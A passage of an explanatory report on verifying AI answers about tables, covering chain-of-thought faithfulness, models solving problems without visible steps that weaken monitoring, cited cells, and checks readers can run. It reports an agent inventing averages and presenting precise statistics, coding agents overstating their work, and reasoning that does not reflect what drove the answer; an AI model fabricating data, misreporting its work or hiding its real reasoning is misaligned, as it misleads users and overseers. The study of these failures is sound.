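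Training the judges on measured examples helped, mainly with wrong answers, where they scored 0.28 to 0.30, compared with only 0.07 to 0.10 on right answers. Part of the difference may be that a small model that gets a problem wrong often commits to the wrong answer in its last step, which gives the judges an easy clue.

A step with low measured importance can still be useful and faithful. In the airline chain, the calculation requires dividing 9,307 by 0.24. But if the model would almost always do that division next anyway, completing it hardly changes the chance of the final answer, so its measured importance is close to zero. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logic problem. Their measure identifies steps that sharply change the chance of the final answer, and a routine table question may not have any.

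They also used it to re-examine the hint test. Without a hint, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses to 100 questions about moral judgement had at least one important step, compared with only 15% with a hint. When given the hint, the model's answers matched it 95% of the time. The hint had often determined the answer before the reasoning began, including in some responses that mentioned it, so a model can name the real cause of its answer and still write reasoning that has no effect on it.

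A model's internal states seem to identify unfaithful reasoning better than its text does. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on internal states and tested it on chains that earlier benchmarks had labelled faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3, its accuracy averaged 74.9% over five sets of questions, where guessing would give 50%. A model that judged only the text averaged 57.5%, and the 2023 method of cutting the chain short averaged 60.7%. The classifier needs access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial models don't have.

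None of these experiments used tables. When a model reasons over a table, readers can check the cells it quotes against the original. This makes it easier to judge whether a step is correct, but not whether the model depended on that step.

### Solving problems without visible steps

Recent models need written steps less than earlier ones did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that help people oversee leading models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

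One of those properties is a model's need to write out hard reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

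OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without written steps partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at this, and some changes to a model's internal design improve it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

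These findings aren't specific to tables, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out steps may still use the steps it does write. But a model that can do 40 minutes' worth of competition mathematics without written steps probably doesn't need to write out two divisions and a subtraction. If it does write them, readers can't tell from the text whether they accurately record the calculation or explain an answer the model already had.

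Du and colleagues cite earlier work which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model is more likely to need written steps to total many rows of a table than to look up a single value. A user can roughly check whether the steps are needed by asking the same question several times with direct prompting and the reasoning mode off. If the model is usually right, it didn't need the steps. If it usually fails without them and succeeds with them, writing them clearly helped, though individual steps may still not describe what the model computed.

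## What can a reader verify from a program, a tool log or cited cells?

A reader can rerun a program to confirm that it produces the stated answer from the data, but not that it fits the question or that the model entered the right values. Cited cells let a reader quickly check a claim against the table, but they don't show how the model reached it. People also miss many errors. In a 2025 study of people who knew SQL, more than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned plausible results.

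### What running the program guarantees

When the answer is an interpreter's output, the program is the computation that produced it from the data. Anyone with the same data can rerun the program and should get the same result. A chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer, or to lead to the same answer again.

*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) introduces Plan-of-SQLs, a system that writes a plan in words, turns each step into a SQL query with at most one condition, and runs the queries in order. Nguyen and colleagues call its explanations 100% faithful because the executed steps produce the answer.

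That is true of the queries but not of the choice of plan, where most of the system's errors arose. For example, the model might leave out a condition, and the database would run the faulty plan exactly as written. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 59.3% on WikiTableQuestions, so many wrong answers came with a full record of the calculation. On 13.58% of these questions, a query failed to run and the system asked the model for the answer directly, so the guarantee no longer applied.

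The guarantee also covers only the steps after the program receives its data. *ExpliCIT-QA*, by Hormazábal Lagos, Bueno Sáez and colleagues (2025), answers questions about images of tables by having one model transcribe the image and another write Python to run on the transcription. Readers can inspect every stage, but the best version averaged only 31.5% accuracy.

One printed example asks for North American net sales in 2013. The code returns the value if the sales column is numeric and an empty string otherwise. The printed transcription contains "$44,517", which pandas would treat as text, so the code would return an empty string. But the system answered 44517, presumably because a step missing from the example removed the dollar sign. A reader who reran the code on the printed transcription would see that its output doesn't match the reported answer.

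When a model simulates code instead of running it, nothing guarantees that the output is what the code would produce. Simulated output can look just like a real session, so a reader needs a log from the software that ran the code rather than output quoted in the model's reply.

### Numbers typed into the program

A model can type values into a program instead of reading them from the table. Here are both approaches to the airline question:

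```python
# Values typed in by the model
print(round(9307 / 0.24 - 6913 / 0.20, 2))

# Values looked up in the file
import pandas as pd
t = pd.read_csv("airline.csv", index_col="Year")
fuel = t["Fuel Expense"].str.replace(r"[$,]", "", regex=True).astype(float)
share = t["Operating Expense Percentage"].str.rstrip("%").astype(float) / 100
total = fuel / share
print(round(total[2018] - total[2017], 2))
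```

Both versions print 4214.17, but only the lookup version depends on the file. If the model had misread $9,307 as $9,703, the typed-in version would print 5864.17 without raising an error. A reader can tell which version a program is by changing the 2018 fuel expense to $9,407 in a copy of the file and running the code again. The lookup version then prints 4630.83, while the typed-in version still prints 4214.17.

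Typed-in numbers aren't always a problem. A threshold may come from the question, and two values from a small table are easy to compare with the original. It's much worse when a number has no source. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining results from several feeding trials. A web tool told it that the figures in one source were in unreadable images. The agent filled in averages from fragments of text and an assumed baseline, typed them into its script, and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals. The statistics looked precise, though some of the underlying measurements were made up. (The agent did label the step a "reconstruction", and some of its other values were real.)

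Looking values up in a file doesn't show that they are real if the model also wrote the file. An agent could save invented numbers as a CSV, and a program that read them would still pass the test of changing a cell. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial research, therefore does not accept a file as evidence for the model's numbers if the model wrote or edited it, even when its contents match a genuine file.

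### Comments, summaries and final answers

The code below a comment such as `# exclude total rows` may not do what the comment says. In *ReCode*, a study of general programming, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found sound reasoning followed by faulty code, and flawed reasoning followed by code that passed the tests. They removed solutions whose code didn't follow the stated plan, but didn't report what share these were. No one seems to have measured how often such mismatches occur in programs that answer table questions.

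The final answer from a tool loop may also differ from what the tool returned. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a language model audit more than 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems, written by open models trained to use Python. In 40–60% of the wrong solutions, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result. In over half of the conflicts, the solving model followed its own reasoning.

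In each of the 16 pairings of four models with four test sets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the tool returned the right result but the model gave a different answer. In one case, Python correctly returned 17 for the squared distance from a point to a curve, and the model answered 18. These percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often models contradict the tool across all answers.

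Other models rely too much on tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted a code executor's results, and models abandoned an average of 33.5% of the answers they had got right without the executor. In *MemToC* (2026), four models followed correct tool results 86–93% of the time, but they also repeated the tool's answer 78–86% of the time when both it and the model's remembered answer were wrong. None of these experiments was about tables, but they suggest checking the tool's result as well as whether the answer matches it.

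A model can also claim more in its summary than the log shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes reports in which an agent cites a real action but claims a broader outcome than the action established. With a table, a model might only count the rows and then claim to have ruled out duplicates.

Sometimes the tool log lacks the call needed to check a claim. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), an automatic rule added 21 such calls across 64 cases. These calls corrected all 10 unsupported claims that were wrong and left unchanged the 11 that happened to be right. The tasks were artificial, and the study covered only two model setups.

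Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, measured how much of an answer a reader could trace by splitting data analysis agents' answers into claims and counting those that the agent's exposed evidence supported. Existing agents scored 60% to 79%. Their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 88%, partly because it has to link each basic claim to a variable in the interpreter and each further conclusion to earlier claims.

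More traceable models weren't reliably more accurate. Qwen3-Coder-30B and Claude Opus 4.5 both had about 74% of their claims supported, but the first scored 51% on TableBench and the second 74%.

### Training a model to cite cells

A model that answers in words can cite the cells behind each step. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (*RSAT*, May 2026) trained six small models to do this. The models write each step in JSON with a list of row and column numbers, so a reader can look up the cells.

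The training had two stages. In the first, the models imitated 900 solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. A program had checked that the JSON was valid, that the cited cells existed and that there were three or four steps, but not that the cells supported the steps. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions and learned from this reward:

R = R_answer + 0.3 R_valid + 0.5 R_support + 0.2 R_brief + R_format

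- R_answer is the overlap in words between the answer and the reference (F1).
- R_valid is the share of cited positions that exist in the table.
- R_support is the probability that the cited values imply the step, averaged over the steps. A small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates it. A step without citations scores 0.
- R_brief is 1 for a step that cites up to three cells and falls to 0 at eight.
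- R_format is −1 if the output isn't valid JSON and 0 otherwise.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call R_support "faithfulness", but it measures whether the cells support the text, not whether the text reflects what determined the answer. These are the results on 500 test questions from WikiTableQuestions, TabFact and FeTaQA, a set with longer answers:

| Model | Support, first stage only | Support, both stages | Answer F1, first stage only | Answer F1, both stages |
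|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.371 | 0.524 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.531 | 0.592 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.576 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.403 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 | 0.546 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 | 0.555 | 0.647 |
| Average | 0.224 | 0.826 | 0.497 | 0.585 |

After the first stage, about 99% of the cited cells existed, but they seldom supported the steps that cited them. Reinforcement learning fixed most of this problem and also improved the answers.

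Removing R_support from the reward lowered the support score from 0.977 to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 for Llama 8B. Without R_brief, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. Removing R_valid lowered support by only 0.03 to 0.04, since the models had already learned to cite real cells.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also had models answer first and add citations afterwards. Only 12.7% of these outputs were in the right format, and most of the rest contained no JSON. The small models struggled with the format, so we can infer little from this result about whether citations a larger model added afterwards would be accurate.

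The support scores should be treated with caution because the same small model supplied the reward and graded the results. The trained models may have learned to write text that this model scores highly, whether or not the citations support it, and no person checked the citations. The grader apparently received the cited values without their headings, and "15" alone can't show that Team A had 15 wins. Some models also wrote only one step per answer, which is easier to support than a long calculation.

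### Why a supporting cell may not be the cause

A model that had memorized the airline answer could still cite the four cells needed to calculate it. Every citation would be correct, but the cells would have had no effect on the answer.

The RSAT experiments suggest that models can find the right answer without citing the right cells. Without R_support, Qwen 7B's citations were close to random, yet its answer F1 rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635. Llama 8B's answer F1 fell only from 0.647 to 0.638.

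A reader can test whether a cited cell affected the answer by changing its value, as with the program, and asking the model again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that cell, and if it changes to match the new value, it very probably did, at least on that run.

Citations can't reveal omissions either, such as the fourth Belgian rider missing from GPT-3's list.

A cited number may also appear in the source but measure something other than what was asked. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on company filings. GPT-6 Astra answered 256 when asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held. The filing listed 256 as the holding of one member firm, while the group held 2,854,645.

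The models rarely miscopied a number. Of the claims that failed any check, 68–82% had the right digits or correct arithmetic but the wrong company, period, unit or other meaning. On questions about groups of firms, about 91% of claims matched the source number, and fewer than half also had the right meaning. Searching a filing for the quoted number would therefore miss most of these errors. (Some arose because the search step hadn't found all the necessary documents.)

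### Do people catch the errors?

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL 12 questions each from BIRD. Ten used a GPT-4o-based tool and could read and edit its queries, and the other ten wrote their own. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the others. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and one user's session kept timing out.

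Of the 65 wrong answers from the tool's users, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result, and the same was true of 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own queries. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the tool's users submitted a query for any name containing "Adam", which also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

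A person is not necessarily a more reliable checker than a current model. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 16 people had up to 20 minutes to repair each faulty query. With ChatGPT available, they finished 32 of 43 attempts and got 23 right. GPT-5.4 alone repaired the same queries 90–100% of the time when asked to debug them. However, some participants deliberately limited the model's help, and only 5 of the 60 prompts about SQL included the full query, the requirements and the columns.

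The format of an explanation may matter too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students saw solutions to school word problems, and most of the solutions contained a planted error.

| Format | Correctly judged right or wrong | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% |
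| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The second column is the better measure because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column. All three interactive formats beat plain prose, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three. The gain therefore seems to come from features such as highlighting and moving through the steps, rather than from code itself.

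In the Plan-of-SQLs study, computer science students correctly predicted the system's true-or-false answers 93.0% of the time from its steps in words and highlighted tables. Given a single SQL query from another method, they were correct 83.7% of the time. Only language models did the separate task of noticing wrong answers. Direct evidence is limited because none of these studies gave people the same table errors in SQL, Python and prose.

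### An order of checks for one answer

It makes sense to begin with the checks that take seconds:

1. Find the log of the run and compare the final answer with the output, including the unit. If there is no log, treat the code as simulated.
2. Check that the program opens the original file, and the right one. Any typed-in number should come from the question or match the table.
3. Match each phrase of the question to a line of code, ignoring the comments. Look for the right year, the right entity and any rows the program should exclude, such as totals.
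4. Print the rows that go into the final calculation, and count any values that became blank. A list of the 39 authors would have exposed the Adam query at once.
5. Work out a few rows by hand, or run the program on a tiny table with a known answer. Only three of the people in Sullivan and colleagues' study compared individual rows with the requirements.
6. If the question has two reasonable meanings, run both. If the results differ, ask the person who posed the question which one they meant.

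If the answer has cited cells but no program, a reader can open each cell, read its headings and unit, and redo the calculation. The reader can then search the rest of the table for rows that meet the condition but have no citation.
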